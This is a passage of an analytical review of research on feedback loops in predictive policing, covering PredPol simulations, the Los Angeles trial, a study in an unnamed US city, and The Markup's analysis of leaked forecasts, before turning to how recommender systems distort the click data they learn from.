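Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, asked whether a feedback loop can create hot spots when the starting data contain no bias. They scattered crimes at random over a 40-by-40 grid, fitted PredPol's formula to the first five days, and then added new random crimes every day.

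In a cell with no extra police, the simulation recorded about 30 per cent of crimes, a rate that Chapman and colleagues estimated by comparing police data with the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Where the formula predicted more crime, the chance of recording rose. The increase was zero for a cell two standard deviations below the average prediction, greatest for a cell two standard deviations above it, and proportional in between. (The standard deviation measures how widely the predictions spread.)

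The loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the cells had split into a heavily policed group with many recorded crimes and a group with few, although crime was still evenly spread. Chapman and colleagues then ran a small test in which patrols no longer affected which crimes were recorded. The formula correctly treated the random crime as background, and the loop disappeared.

Much of this effect comes from the patrol rule, which measures each cell against the spread of all the predictions. The top cells get the full increase and the bottom cells get none, however close together they are. Suppose the predictions average 3 recorded crimes a day with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cell at 3.1 gets the most police attention and a cell at 2.9 gets none, even though the 7 per cent difference between them arose by chance. PredPol's top-20 list exaggerates small differences like this, unlike the urn's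 proportional rule.

The loop also needs a lot of crime. In one run, 16,000 crimes a day fell on the 1,600 cells, or ten per cell, whereas Baltimore's police data contain fewer than 300 a day for the whole city. Chapman and colleagues also tried a more realistic crime profile, based on three months of police data from Hackney. (They call the data Kent-like, but Hackney is a London borough.) Recorded crime then reinforced itself less, but it also had little relation to true crime, and they describe the result as inconclusive. The same problem occurred with the random data when they used similarly low crime numbers. This is probably because a patrol's effect on a cell's count grows in proportion to the crime there, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that crime, so noise hides the effect in cells with little crime.

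The hot spots also did not form when the simulation recorded more crime without patrols and patrols added less to the record. This matches the urn model, in which distortion is small when k is low.

### Baltimore

A department that drops PredPol would probably go back to hot-spot maps drawn from past crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with two such maps in Baltimore, one using a month of crimes and the other a year. Both were density maps, which place a small smooth hill on each past crime and add up the hills. Officers go where the total is high.

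The simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019 and replayed the crimes in the city's public data on the dates when they happened. Each day the algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods, the officers found some of the crimes, and both discovered and reported crimes went into the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined:

- 40 or 400 officers
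- no reporting by residents, or a 40 per cent chance that they report any given crime
- all crimes, or aggravated assaults only

A simulated officer had a 50 per cent chance of finding each crime that happened in the neighbourhood that day. With two officers the chance rose to 75 per cent, and with three to 87.5 per cent. Semsar and colleagues chose 50 per cent as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate.

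The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers found. To measure fairness, they compared the shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods (classified by their largest racial group), both directly and relative to each group's share of crime. They also measured how unevenly police were spread across neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every neighbourhood gets the same number and close to 1 if one gets nearly all of them.

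On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure, and the smallest gap between neighbourhoods in six, though some of these margins were very small. In a wider set of runs with reporting rates from 0 to 60 per cent, PredPol found about 28 per cent more crimes than the one-month map but only 5 per cent more than the one-year map. Its racial gap relative to crime was about 10 per cent smaller than the one-year map's, but it did only 0.3 per cent better on the spread of police over neighbourhoods.

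The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each gap widened during the simulation.

| Gap | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

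Gaps between neighbourhoods changed about twice as fast under PredPol as under the one-year map. On one measure they changed 9 per cent faster under PredPol than under the one-month map, but on the other they changed 8 per cent faster under the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues' warning that PredPol amplifies bias faster is therefore well supported only in comparison with the one-year map.

The simulation's design also favored the one-year map, because Semsar and colleagues assumed that the police knew about every crime committed before the first day. On day 300, the one-year window still included 65 days of this complete record, while the one-month window no longer included any of it by early February. No real department starts with a complete record, so the advantage of a longer window is probably smaller in practice.

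PredPol was the most accurate method on the first day in four of the eight settings, and the one-year map was the most accurate on the last day in six. This suggests that a first-day comparison could favour the wrong system, but the evidence is weak because the first day was New Year's Day and the 20 runs replayed the same crimes, although where officers went and what they found varied. The trend over all 300 days is better evidence, and PredPol's accuracy fell in five settings.

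### Which neighbourhoods got more police?

PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. With all crimes, Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white, were among the places that most often received more police than their share of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Semsar and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to the data, because white neighbourhoods had a much larger share of the crime in the city's worst areas when they counted all offences than when they counted only assaults.

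This reversal also explains why some racial gaps narrowed. If Black neighbourhoods start with a larger share of police and the loop moves officers towards white ones, the gap shrinks until the shares are equal and then opens in the other direction. In every case where a racial gap narrowed, the loop was moving officers away from the neighbourhoods that started with the larger share, so stopping a simulation at 300 days could make a temporary improvement look lasting.

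The Baltimore and Oakland results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different benchmarks. Lum and Isaac compared patrols with a survey that did not depend on the police. Semsar and colleagues treated the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that happened, which they acknowledge is untrue. If Baltimore's officers had recorded a larger share of offences in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere before 2019, the simulation would count the extra patrols there as a fair response to crime. It can show how an algorithm drifts from the police records, but not how inaccurate those records already were.

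### Does the bias come from the data or the model?

Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, because two different models made the same error. Chapman and colleagues blame the model, because hot spots formed from unbiased data. Semsar and colleagues object that the same formula produced no hot spots in Chapman and colleagues' own test without police recording. They also say the simulated police went only to the ten top-ranked regions, which could create hot spots by itself. Chapman and colleagues describe a graded rule instead, although it has a similar effect.

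The disagreement is partly about words. In Oakland and Bogotá the error was in the records before any forecast, and a model fitted to them could not detect it. In Chapman and colleagues' simulation the records started out fair, and patrols introduced the error by changing what got recorded. The formula was necessary for that result but didn't cause it alone. A better question is how much the choice of model changes the outcome. In Baltimore it made some difference even on day one, when the three algorithms placed officers differently despite all using complete records.

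The size of the error in the records also matters. Semsar and colleagues describe a test by Brantingham, one of PredPol's developers, who altered crime counts by 2 to 20 per cent to imitate officers who upgrade or downgrade offences. Adding 10 per cent more crimes changed the model's fitted parameters by more than one standard deviation, but a larger share of crimes had to be removed to have the same effect. This is reassuring about small errors in how officers classify crimes, but the gap between Oakland's police records and its drug survey was much larger.

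### Patrols that cannot deter

None of the four simulations let patrols prevent crime, an effect that could dampen the feedback loop. In the Baltimore simulation, burglaries happened on their recorded dates wherever the simulated officers were. Yet the National Academies describe deterring crime, usually by sending more officers, as the main purpose of early place-based forecasting.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose residents report a share r of crimes and a patrol finds a share d of all crimes, whether or not anyone reports them. Every 100 crimes in a patrolled neighbourhood then produce 100 × (r + (1 − r)d) records, against 100 × r without a patrol. If the patrol also prevents a share D of crimes, the two numbers are equal when:

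D = 1 − r / (r + (1 − r)d)

The loop dampens if patrols prevent more than a share D of crime, and amplifies if they prevent less. With Baltimore's values for one officer, r = 0.4 and d = 0.5, D is 43 per cent. Hardly any patrol could prevent that much crime, so the loop would still have amplified with a plausible amount of deterrence added.

But d = 0.5 is far too high for most offences. If police find 6 crimes for every 80 that victims and witnesses report, and residents report 40 per cent of crimes, then police find about 3 per cent of all crimes. With d = 0.03, D falls to about 4 per cent, which is a modest amount for a patrol to prevent. So for burglary, the loop could easily run in the opposite direction to the one in the simulations.

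If residents report no crimes, r is zero and D is 100 per cent. An unpatrolled neighbourhood then has no recorded crime, so no realistic amount of deterrence can give a patrolled one a lower count. Resident reports were absent in half of the Baltimore settings and are nearly absent for drug possession. The lack of deterrence in these simulations is therefore a serious objection to using them for burglary, but a much weaker one for drug offences.

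Another omission could instead lead the simulation to understate the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues note that officers may be more alert in areas flagged as high-crime and record more of what they see there, but detection in their simulation depends only on the number of officers.

### From a simulated city to a real department

A simulation lets a researcher remove one step and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible in a working police force. The clearest example is Chapman and colleagues' test without police recording, which is good evidence that recording by patrols can create hot spots from random crime. The Baltimore runs similarly show that hot-spot maps can drift in the same way as PredPol, at least when patrols find a large share of crime and prevent none.

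Whether a particular department's data behaved this way depends on quantities the researchers assumed, mainly how many unrecorded crimes a patrol finds and how many it prevents. The simulated officers also went exactly where the algorithm sent them, which real officers may not do.

*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), HRDAG's own summary of the Oakland study, concludes that the algorithm would have sent police back to the communities they were already over-policing. The first Oakland run supports the claim about where police would have gone. The summary also describes a vicious cycle in which officers record even more crime there, but the only evidence from Oakland for that cycle is the assumed 20 per cent.

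## Has the loop been observed in working police departments?

The best evidence on working departments comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, a change of settings in another large American city, and several million PredPol forecasts that journalists found on an unprotected server.

A feedback loop in patrol forecasting can occur only if officers patrol the forecast areas, their presence changes what enters the records, and the changed records alter later forecasts. To detect a runaway loop, a study must track all three steps for long enough to see the error grow.

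### The Los Angeles trial

From November 2011 to January 2013, the Los Angeles police tested PredPol's algorithm in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately picked 20 squares, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map, only that the squares were high-risk places to visit when they had time to spare. They recorded on the car's computer when they entered and left a square, which gave the researchers a daily total of patrol minutes.

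Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, report that crime fell by 7.4 per cent at the average level of patrol when officers carried the algorithm's map, and by 3.5 per cent when they carried the analyst's. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but this does not make the difference between them significant. The data support the paper's statement that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's map prevented more crime, but not the claim in its introduction that algorithmic methods "double the amount of crime prevented".

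The two percentages also depend on patrol time, which was not randomly assigned. The researchers calculated them from the relation between patrol minutes and crime, scaled to an average day. Officers visited the squares in their spare time, and they had less of it on days with many burglaries. More patrol minutes would therefore tend to go with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. This makes the 7.4 per cent weaker evidence of deterrence than the word "randomised" suggests.

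### Arrests inside the squares

Brantingham and colleagues then used the same trial to ask whether the algorithm led to biased arrests. They counted arrests for all offences on days with each map, both in the whole division and inside the 20 squares.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the division, analyst's map | 1,016 | 1,614 | 2,840 |
| Arrests in the division, algorithm's map | 1,092 | 1,531 | 2,702 |
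| Arrests inside the squares, analyst's map | 33 | 34 | 102 |
| Arrests inside the squares, algorithm's map | 61 | 57 | 208 |
| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the squares, analyst's map | 14.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the squares, algorithm's map | 8.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

(North Hollywood had 82 days with the analyst's map and 70 with the algorithm's, so the researchers scaled up the algorithm's arrest counts to match.)

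"Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?" reports no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when analysts chose the squares to patrol and days when an algorithm did, either across whole police divisions or inside the squares. Total arrests in the divisions hardly changed either. But only about 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on algorithm days took place inside the squares, so the division totals consist almost entirely of arrests that neither map could have influenced directly.

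Arrests inside the squares nearly doubled, from 169 to 326. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's more accurate predictions. Its squares contained two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analyst's, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This fits the hit rates from the Southwest division, where the algorithm's squares also contained about twice as much crime as the analyst's.

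The ratio of arrests to crimes is a poor test for a feedback loop, though. When an officer on patrol comes across an offence, records it and arrests someone, both numbers go up by one. Patrols could add many records to a square without changing the ratio.

The doubling also doesn't measure how many arrests a patrol adds, because officers were patrolling both sets of squares. The algorithm drew its map every day, including days when officers carried the analyst's, so the researchers could have compared arrests inside the algorithm's squares on days when officers were and weren't told to patrol them. Their paper does not include that comparison.

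Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, are founders of PredPol. That is a reason to check the analysis, although they have also published results that did not suit the company. The Markup describes another 2018 study, led by one of the founders, which estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The company's chief executive told The Markup that it did not change the algorithm after the study because the fairer version would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not send the study to its police clients.

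### Why alternating days hide a loop that builds up

The daily lottery is a good way to compare two maps, but it cannot detect a slow change in the data that both maps use. Suppose that on Monday the officers carry the algorithm's map and record three extra car thefts in one square. The thefts enter the division's database that night. On Tuesday the algorithm fits its model to that database and the analyst consults the same database to draw the other map, so Monday's patrol influences both maps.

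Let h be the effect on today's records of all the earlier patrols together, and b the effect of today's map. Recorded crime on the two kinds of day is then:

- with the algorithm's map: usual level + h + b
- with the analyst's map: usual level + h

Subtracting one from the other leaves b and cancels h, which is the effect of a feedback loop. If algorithm-led patrols had pushed up recorded crime in Southwest by 1 per cent a week, records would have been about 40 per cent higher by the end of the 34 weeks. The increase would have appeared on both kinds of day, so the comparison would have shown no difference. To measure h, researchers would need some divisions that used the algorithm throughout and others that never did.

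The trial was also short for detecting a feedback loop. PredPol fitted its model to the past 365 days, and the longest run, in Southwest, included 117 usable days with the algorithm's map. Even on the last day, the algorithm had directed patrols on less than a third of the days in the model's window.

The choice of crimes made a loop even less likely, because victims usually report burglaries and vehicle thefts themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept that reported crime might produce some feedback, but say it would draw patrols towards places where residents call the police. They limit their conclusion to these inputs and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecasts arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. People who cite the trial as evidence against feedback loops tend to leave out this condition.

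### Isaac's re-analysis

Isaac raises three objections to the arrest study. The algorithm targeted three property crimes, but the researchers counted arrests of every kind. They compared raw arrest counts, although the racial make-up of the divisions differs widely. And a test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove there is none.

The last objection is clearly right. So is the first, and it affects the loop more than Isaac says. In the city's data, what he calls quality-of-life offences, such as loitering and drug possession, were the largest category of arrests in Foothill, at over 41 per cent, while property crime made up 10.7 per cent. Most of the additional arrests inside the squares were therefore probably for offences that PredPol did not use in Los Angeles. Those arrests could not have fed back into the forecasts, but they could have if the department had included such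 offences.

Isaac converted the raw arrest numbers inside PredPol's squares to rates per 100,000 residents of each racial group. He found a significant difference between groups, and only the rise for Black residents was significant by itself. Outside the squares, the only significant change was a fall in arrests of white people. He concludes that PredPol may have increased arrests of Black residents in all three divisions.

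This correction creates a new problem. The same people lived in each division on both kinds of day, so population cancels out of any comparison between the days. Arrests of Black people inside the Southwest squares rose from 71 to 158, an increase of 122 per cent in both counts and rates. But using rates can change how strong the evidence appears. In Foothill the counts were 2 and 9. If 5,000 Black people lived there, the rates would be 40 and 180 per 100,000. A significance test that treats rates as counts would give the same result as if police had made 40 and 180 arrests, so a small sample can produce a very small p-value.

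In the original counts, the odds that an arrested person was Black, rather than Latino or white, were about 1.4 times as high in the algorithm's squares as in the analyst's, comparing within each division. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.1, and would be wider if officers often arrested several people at once. The trial is therefore compatible with either no change in racial shares or a doubling of those odds. Brantingham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that their results show arrest rates for Black and Latino people "were not impacted", and Isaac overstates it in the other direction.

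His second analysis covers a longer period and is better suited to studying feedback. He sorted each division's census areas into four groups by the amount of crime reported before the trial, and compared monthly arrest rates before and after the trial began. In the group with the most reported crime, arrest rates for Black residents rose by 47.5 per cent in Foothill, 38 per cent in Southwest and 55.5 per cent in North Hollywood. Arrest rates for Latino residents in the same areas rose by 25 to 45 per cent.

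A loop that built up over time could produce this pattern, and the comparison of alternate days would have missed it. But Isaac had no comparison group of divisions that did not use PredPol, so a citywide change in arrest policy would produce the same result. His figures also contain an error. He gives the same monthly rates for Foothill and North Hollywood, 427 rising to 644 per 100,000, a rise of 51 per cent that matches neither of the percentages he reports. The analysis is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a comparison group.

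Isaac also looked for signs that forecasting had led officers to alter crime figures, which they may be tempted to do if their department judges them by the figures for particular places. Invented numbers tend to have an uneven mix of last digits, so he checked the last digits of the property crime counts. Unusual patterns appeared in two months of the trial in Foothill and one in Southwest, but they did not increase significantly in any division during the trial. In North Hollywood they became more common afterwards. Isaac calls that trend significant at the 5 per cent level, but his table marks it as significant only at 10 per cent. These results are weak evidence that officers manipulated the figures.

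### A change of inputs in another city

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American police department, which Jabri agreed not to name, in a jurisdiction of more than a million people. PredPol gave its officers the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district for every shift. An administrative change in late 2019 made it possible to compare similar squares with and without a patrol instruction:

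1. Until 20 November 2019 the day-shift list used car break-ins, car thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunshots.
2. On that date the department added burglaries of homes and businesses, which altered the list.
3. PredPol kept computing the old list in the background, although officers no longer received it.

After the change, some squares scored high enough for the old list but got no patrol instruction. Jabri compared them with squares that had been on the list before the change, allowing for each square's usual crime level, its recent crimes and anything that affected the whole district that day. The official in charge of PredPol said the timing was effectively random, and the officers did not know anything had changed.

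The table shows the estimated effect of putting a square on the list, per 1,000 squares per day shift.

| What police recorded | Average in listed squares | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| The same crimes, including the eight surrounding squares | 25.3 | −4.8 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 |

A district fills 1,000 places on the list in about six weeks, so 2.9 fewer crimes is roughly one fewer serious crime per district every two weeks. The drop was larger when Jabri included the surrounding squares, which suggests that offenders did not simply move to nearby squares.

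Police learn of most of these serious crimes from victims, so a fall in recorded cases probably reflects deterrence. Traffic incidents are mostly recorded when an officer stops a driver, so a rise probably reflects detection. Listing a square therefore seems to have dampened the loop for serious crime and amplified it for traffic offences. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which types of crime a department includes in its forecast. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the loop can reverse for burglary but hardly ever for offences that nobody reports.

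The department did not use traffic incidents as an input, but it did use calls about gunshots. Nearby officers may hear shots and report them, or residents may be more willing to call when police are around. Such calls are therefore the one input that moved in the amplifying direction. If the forecast had counted every record equally, the fall in serious crimes would have outweighed the rise in these calls by about 2.3 records per 1,000 listings. The overall effect in this city would then have been dampening. (The serious crimes include burglaries, which entered the forecast only after the change, so the sum is approximate.)

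These numbers are also the best available check on the Oakland simulation, in which each flagged square had a 20 per cent chance a day of gaining extra incidents. In the city Jabri studied, a listed square gained a traffic incident on about 0.08 per cent of day shifts, about 250 times less often. A square listed every day for a year would gain about 0.3 traffic incidents and 0.2 calls about gunshots, and have about one fewer serious crime, compared with a gain of about 73 incidents in the simulation. Drug possession may be easier to find than traffic offences, and officers in Oakland might have searched harder. But the gap is so large that the simulated loop still looks far too strong to represent ordinary patrols made in spare time during a shift.

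The estimate for serious crime has a standard error of about 1.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly six fewer crimes. The effect on traffic incidents is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimated rise in gunshot calls is larger than their average rate in listed squares, which suggests the estimate is too high. Jabri checked the crime result by comparing squares just above and just below the cut-off for the list, and found a fall of 64 per cent. This supports the finding that crime fell, but the size of the fall is hard to believe because PredPol suggested that officers spend only about six minutes an hour in a square.

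The department didn't store vehicle locations, so there is no record of where the officers went. Jabri treats the rise in gunshot calls as a sign that they visited the listed squares. This argument is partly circular, because their presence is also supposed to explain the rise.

Listing a place affected racial groups differently. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by 0.34 per 1,000 listings, from an expected 0.41, while arrests of Black people barely changed. In traffic incidents, arrests of Black people rose somewhat and those of other groups did not change detectably. Jabri (2023), in a later version of *Algorithmic Policing*, reports the same effects on crime and suggests that listing a place may worsen unequal enforcement there. The arrests were not used to make the forecasts, so this inequality could grow without a feedback loop.

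Larger-scale evidence points in the same direction. Jabri cites research by Chalfin and co-authors, who found that larger American police forces reduce serious crime and record more low-level offences, especially by Black people. Brantingham and colleagues review experiments on hot-spot policing, in which departments concentrate patrols on a few high-crime places. The experiments suggest that visible police deter crime without contact with offenders, and that the effect lasts for a while after they leave and extends to nearby streets. For reported crime, then, deterrence is better supported than the simulations' assumption that patrols prevent nothing. However, Isaac describes a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where districts that used predictive models saw no significant change in property crime.

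### Did officers follow the forecasts?

If officers ignore the forecast map, it cannot change the crime records, and no loop forms. In the Los Angeles trial, officers followed the map at least some of the time. According to The Markup, the inspector general of the city's police commission later found that officers spent less than a minute at most PredPol locations and more than an hour at a few. In Plainfield, New Jersey, police logged a response to fewer than 2 per cent of the forecasts, although they may not have logged every visit.

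Burbank, California, required officers to spend 45 minutes in each of three assigned squares. Many objected, Isaac reports, because the software sent them to obvious places such as sports stadiums and shopping centres. It also sometimes sent them to the area around a police station after a surge in reports there. Records can mislead a forecast in this way because people don't always report a crime where it happened.

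Semsar and colleagues suspected that officers are more alert in flagged areas and record more there. The only evidence so far is that officers told a deputy chief in Los Angeles they felt "hyper-alert" when sent to a flagged square.

### Forecasts from 38 departments

The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, which Gizmodo had found in cloud storage with no password. In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. The same was true of low-income households in 27 places and of white residents in 8.

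The link between forecasts and race was weaker than these counts suggest. The Markup also measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the number of forecasts in a neighbourhood and its racial make-up. The median was 0.16 for the Black share of residents, 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the white share. The link was weak partly because the software flagged car parks in affluent areas, and the analysis assigned those forecasts to the people who lived nearby.

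The company's chief executive answered that any neighbourhoods with more patrol boxes had them because residents there reported crimes at a higher rate. The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced existing policing and at worst would reinforce it. Either explanation would account for more forecasts in the same neighbourhoods, so telling them apart would take an independent measure of crime, such as the drug survey that Lum and Isaac used in Oakland. Showing a loop would also require evidence that the disparity grew over time, which a total for the whole period cannot provide.

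To look for effects on policing, reporters from The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests and obtained arrest data from 11 departments. Arrest rates in flagged areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. This fits the logs in which officers ignored most forecasts, but the comparison has the same weakness as the Los Angeles trial. If earlier patrols had already raised arrests in a neighbourhood, arrests would be higher on days with and without a forecast, and the comparison would miss the increase.

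In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol forecast an assault at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex, 3,276 times in 614 days. The company said the department received repeated forecasts because it had set up too many shifts. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the rest for drug possession or outstanding warrants. If officers had answered five forecasts a day and found new offences each time, there should have been far more arrests. Patrols seem to have done little to keep the forecasts going.

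### Which offences departments chose to forecast

The Markup found that some PredPol customers did forecast drug crime, which had been a hypothetical question in the dispute over the Oakland study. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 forecasts for drug-related offences over 828 days, or more than 11 a day. Other forecasts there were labelled as drunk driving and traffic offences. The company said it advised against forecasting offences that have no clear victim and leave room for officers' discretion, but that each agency made its own choice.

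Kent police in England did something similar in 2013, according to a passage from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* that Isaac quotes. They added nuisance offences to the model, which predicted those offences best. O'Neil's explanation is that people commit nuisance offences in the same places day after day, while burglars move around. Another possibility is that officers record most of the nuisance offences in the places they already patrol, which makes new records easy to predict from earlier ones. The hit rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

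A department like Piscataway's is the most likely place to find an amplifying loop. Its forecasts used offences that officers mostly discover themselves, and Jabri's results suggest that patrols raise the recorded count of such offences. But nobody has measured how much extra drug crime Piscataway's patrols recorded, or whether the forecasts then shifted towards the streets they had patrolled. Researchers had good data in Los Angeles, but the forecasts there were for property crime.

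### The retreat from PredPol

Almost 60 American cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. In The Markup's data, use ended before January 2021 in 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, including Los Angeles, where it ended in April 2020. Law360 Canada also reports that Los Angeles has discontinued the software, and that homicides there fell by 19 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The fall in homicides has little bearing on the end of the software's use, because the Los Angeles trial targeted burglary and vehicle crime and the fall came about five years after the last forecasts for the city.

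The same article quotes the inspector general's audit as saying that PredPol used ten years of crime data, whereas in the trial it used one. With the longer window, each new patrol record would have less influence, so an error would build up more slowly, but a bias already in the records would last up to ten times as long. The trial is therefore an imperfect guide to how the later version behaved.

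The loop has also become harder to study as departments have stopped using PredPol. The Markup asked departments for PredPol's logs of when officers visited each square, and many replied that they no longer had access to them because they had stopped using the product. Researchers need these logs to connect a forecast with a patrol and that patrol with a new crime record.

### Which links have researchers observed?

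Researchers have seen officers follow forecasts in trials, and have found signs that many ignored them in everyday use. They have reasonable evidence from one city that sending officers to a square reduced recorded serious crime, and weaker evidence that it increased records of traffic offences and gunshots. The step from records to forecasts needs no field test, because PredPol's formula raises a square's score whenever a new incident enters its records. No study has measured how much the incidents that patrols added to the records changed where later patrols went.

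None of these studies of working departments has yet found the full loop, in which forecasts, patrols and records push one another further from the truth over months or years. The Los Angeles trial could not have detected it. For crimes that victims report, the available measurements suggest that the loop is weak and may even dampen errors. An amplifying loop remains likely for drug and public-order offences, but nobody has followed the records from one round to the next in the departments that forecast those offences.

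## How do recommendations distort the data recommenders learn from?

A patrol forecast can change police records only if officers follow it, and many officers didn't. A recommender's choices take effect automatically, because the same software picks the items, displays them and logs the clicks.

Few users rate what they watch or buy, so platforms train mostly on implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays and purchases. A click is fair evidence of interest, but a missing click is ambiguous, because the user may have passed over the item or never seen it. A model that learns from clicks alone treats both cases as lack of interest. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call the problem algorithmic confounding, meaning that logged data mix users' own preferences with the effect of earlier recommendations.

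### Two films that people like equally

Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a week and room on its home page for one film, either A or B. Half the people who see either film click on it. In the first week, the site happens to show A to the first 600 visitors and B to the other 400. At the end of each week, a model estimates interest in each film by dividing its total clicks by the site's total visitors. The following week, the site shows everyone the film with the higher estimate.

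| Week | Visitors shown A | Visitors shown B | Total clicks on A | Total clicks on B | Estimated interest in A | Estimated interest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,300 | 200 | 43% | 7% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,800 | 200 | 45% | 5% |

By the tenth week the estimate for B is 2 per cent, although half the visitors would still click on it. This is a runaway feedback loop for B. The estimate for A gets closer to the correct 50 per cent every week, so an engineer who checked only the film on display would think the model was improving.

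The lock-in happens because the site always shows the top film, much as PredPol lists only its top 20 squares. If the site showed the films in proportion to their clicks, it would behave like Pólya's urn with equal crime rates, and the split would stay near 60 to 40.

Logging who saw what also helps, because the site can then divide clicks by showings, which gives 50 per cent for both films after the first week. But suppose that only 190 of the 400 people who saw B clicked on it. Bad luck alone produces a result that low about one time in six. B's estimate is then 47.5 per cent, and it stays there because the site now shows A to every visitor. The error doesn't grow, but it lasts unless A has a long unlucky run.

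### How different users come to look the same

The same gap in the data can hide differences between people. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two users. One likes drama and horror, the other drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender shows both of them a drama first, and both rate it highly. The retrained model shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly, and it ends up treating their tastes as identical even though every rating was honest. A recommender that picked films at random would eventually show both users a science-fiction film and find the difference, but its suggestions would be poor.

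Chaney and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated community of 100 users. Ten new items arrive at every step, and each user picks one item they haven't picked before. Each user has a fixed utility for each item, a number between 0 and 1 for how much they would get out of it, so recommendations can change what users pick but not what they like.

Users know nearly all of an item's utility before they choose (98 per cent on average), but they also favour the top of the list. Each user picks the item with the highest value of:

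P × n^(−0.8)

where P is the part of the utility the user knows and n is the item's position in the list. An item with P = 0.5 in first place scores 0.5. An item with P = 0.8 in second place scores 0.8 × 0.574, or 0.46, so the user takes the first item despite preferring the second. An item in tenth place has to be worth more than six times as much as the item at the top.

The simulation compared four common methods, which rank items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by matrix factorisation. It also included two reference systems, one that ranks items at random and an "ideal" one that ranks them by each user's true utility. In the single-training runs, Chaney and colleagues let the community run for 50 steps without a model, trained each method once, and observed it for 50 more steps. In the repeated-training runs, they trained after ten steps and retrained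 at each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike people's behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both picked divided by the number that either has picked. If two users have each picked 50 items and 25 of these are the same, the index is 25/75, or 0.33. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then subtracted the index the same pair would have had under the ideal system. The subtraction removes the similarity that is desirable because people with similar tastes should pick similar things.

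After a single training, users became slightly more alike than the ideal, then drifted back. With repeated training, every method except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users whose behaviour converged more also tended to lose more utility relative to the ideal. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random rather than by similarity, the popularity ranking produced the most convergence and the attribute-based method the least. Matrix factorisation and the attribute-based method had about the same effect on similar pairs, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly over the items.

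The two schedules differ in more than the number of retrainings, which weakens the comparison as evidence for a loop. The single-training model learned from 5,000 choices (100 users over 50 steps) that no earlier model had influenced. The repeatedly trained model started with 1,000 such choices, and by the last step about nine-tenths of its data came from users who had been looking at its own lists. Its use of that data is the loop, but its smaller supply of uninfluenced choices is a separate difference. The utility result also depends partly on the assumption that users already know 98 per cent of an item's value to them. A recommender can tell such users very little, though it can still make good items harder to reach.

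### A replication, and a loop among creators

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' study using *T-RECS*, their own open-source simulation package. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and ran 400 trials of each method instead of ten. Their results were qualitatively similar. Users converged much more under repeated training, and after a single training most methods showed a jump followed by a decline or a slower rise.

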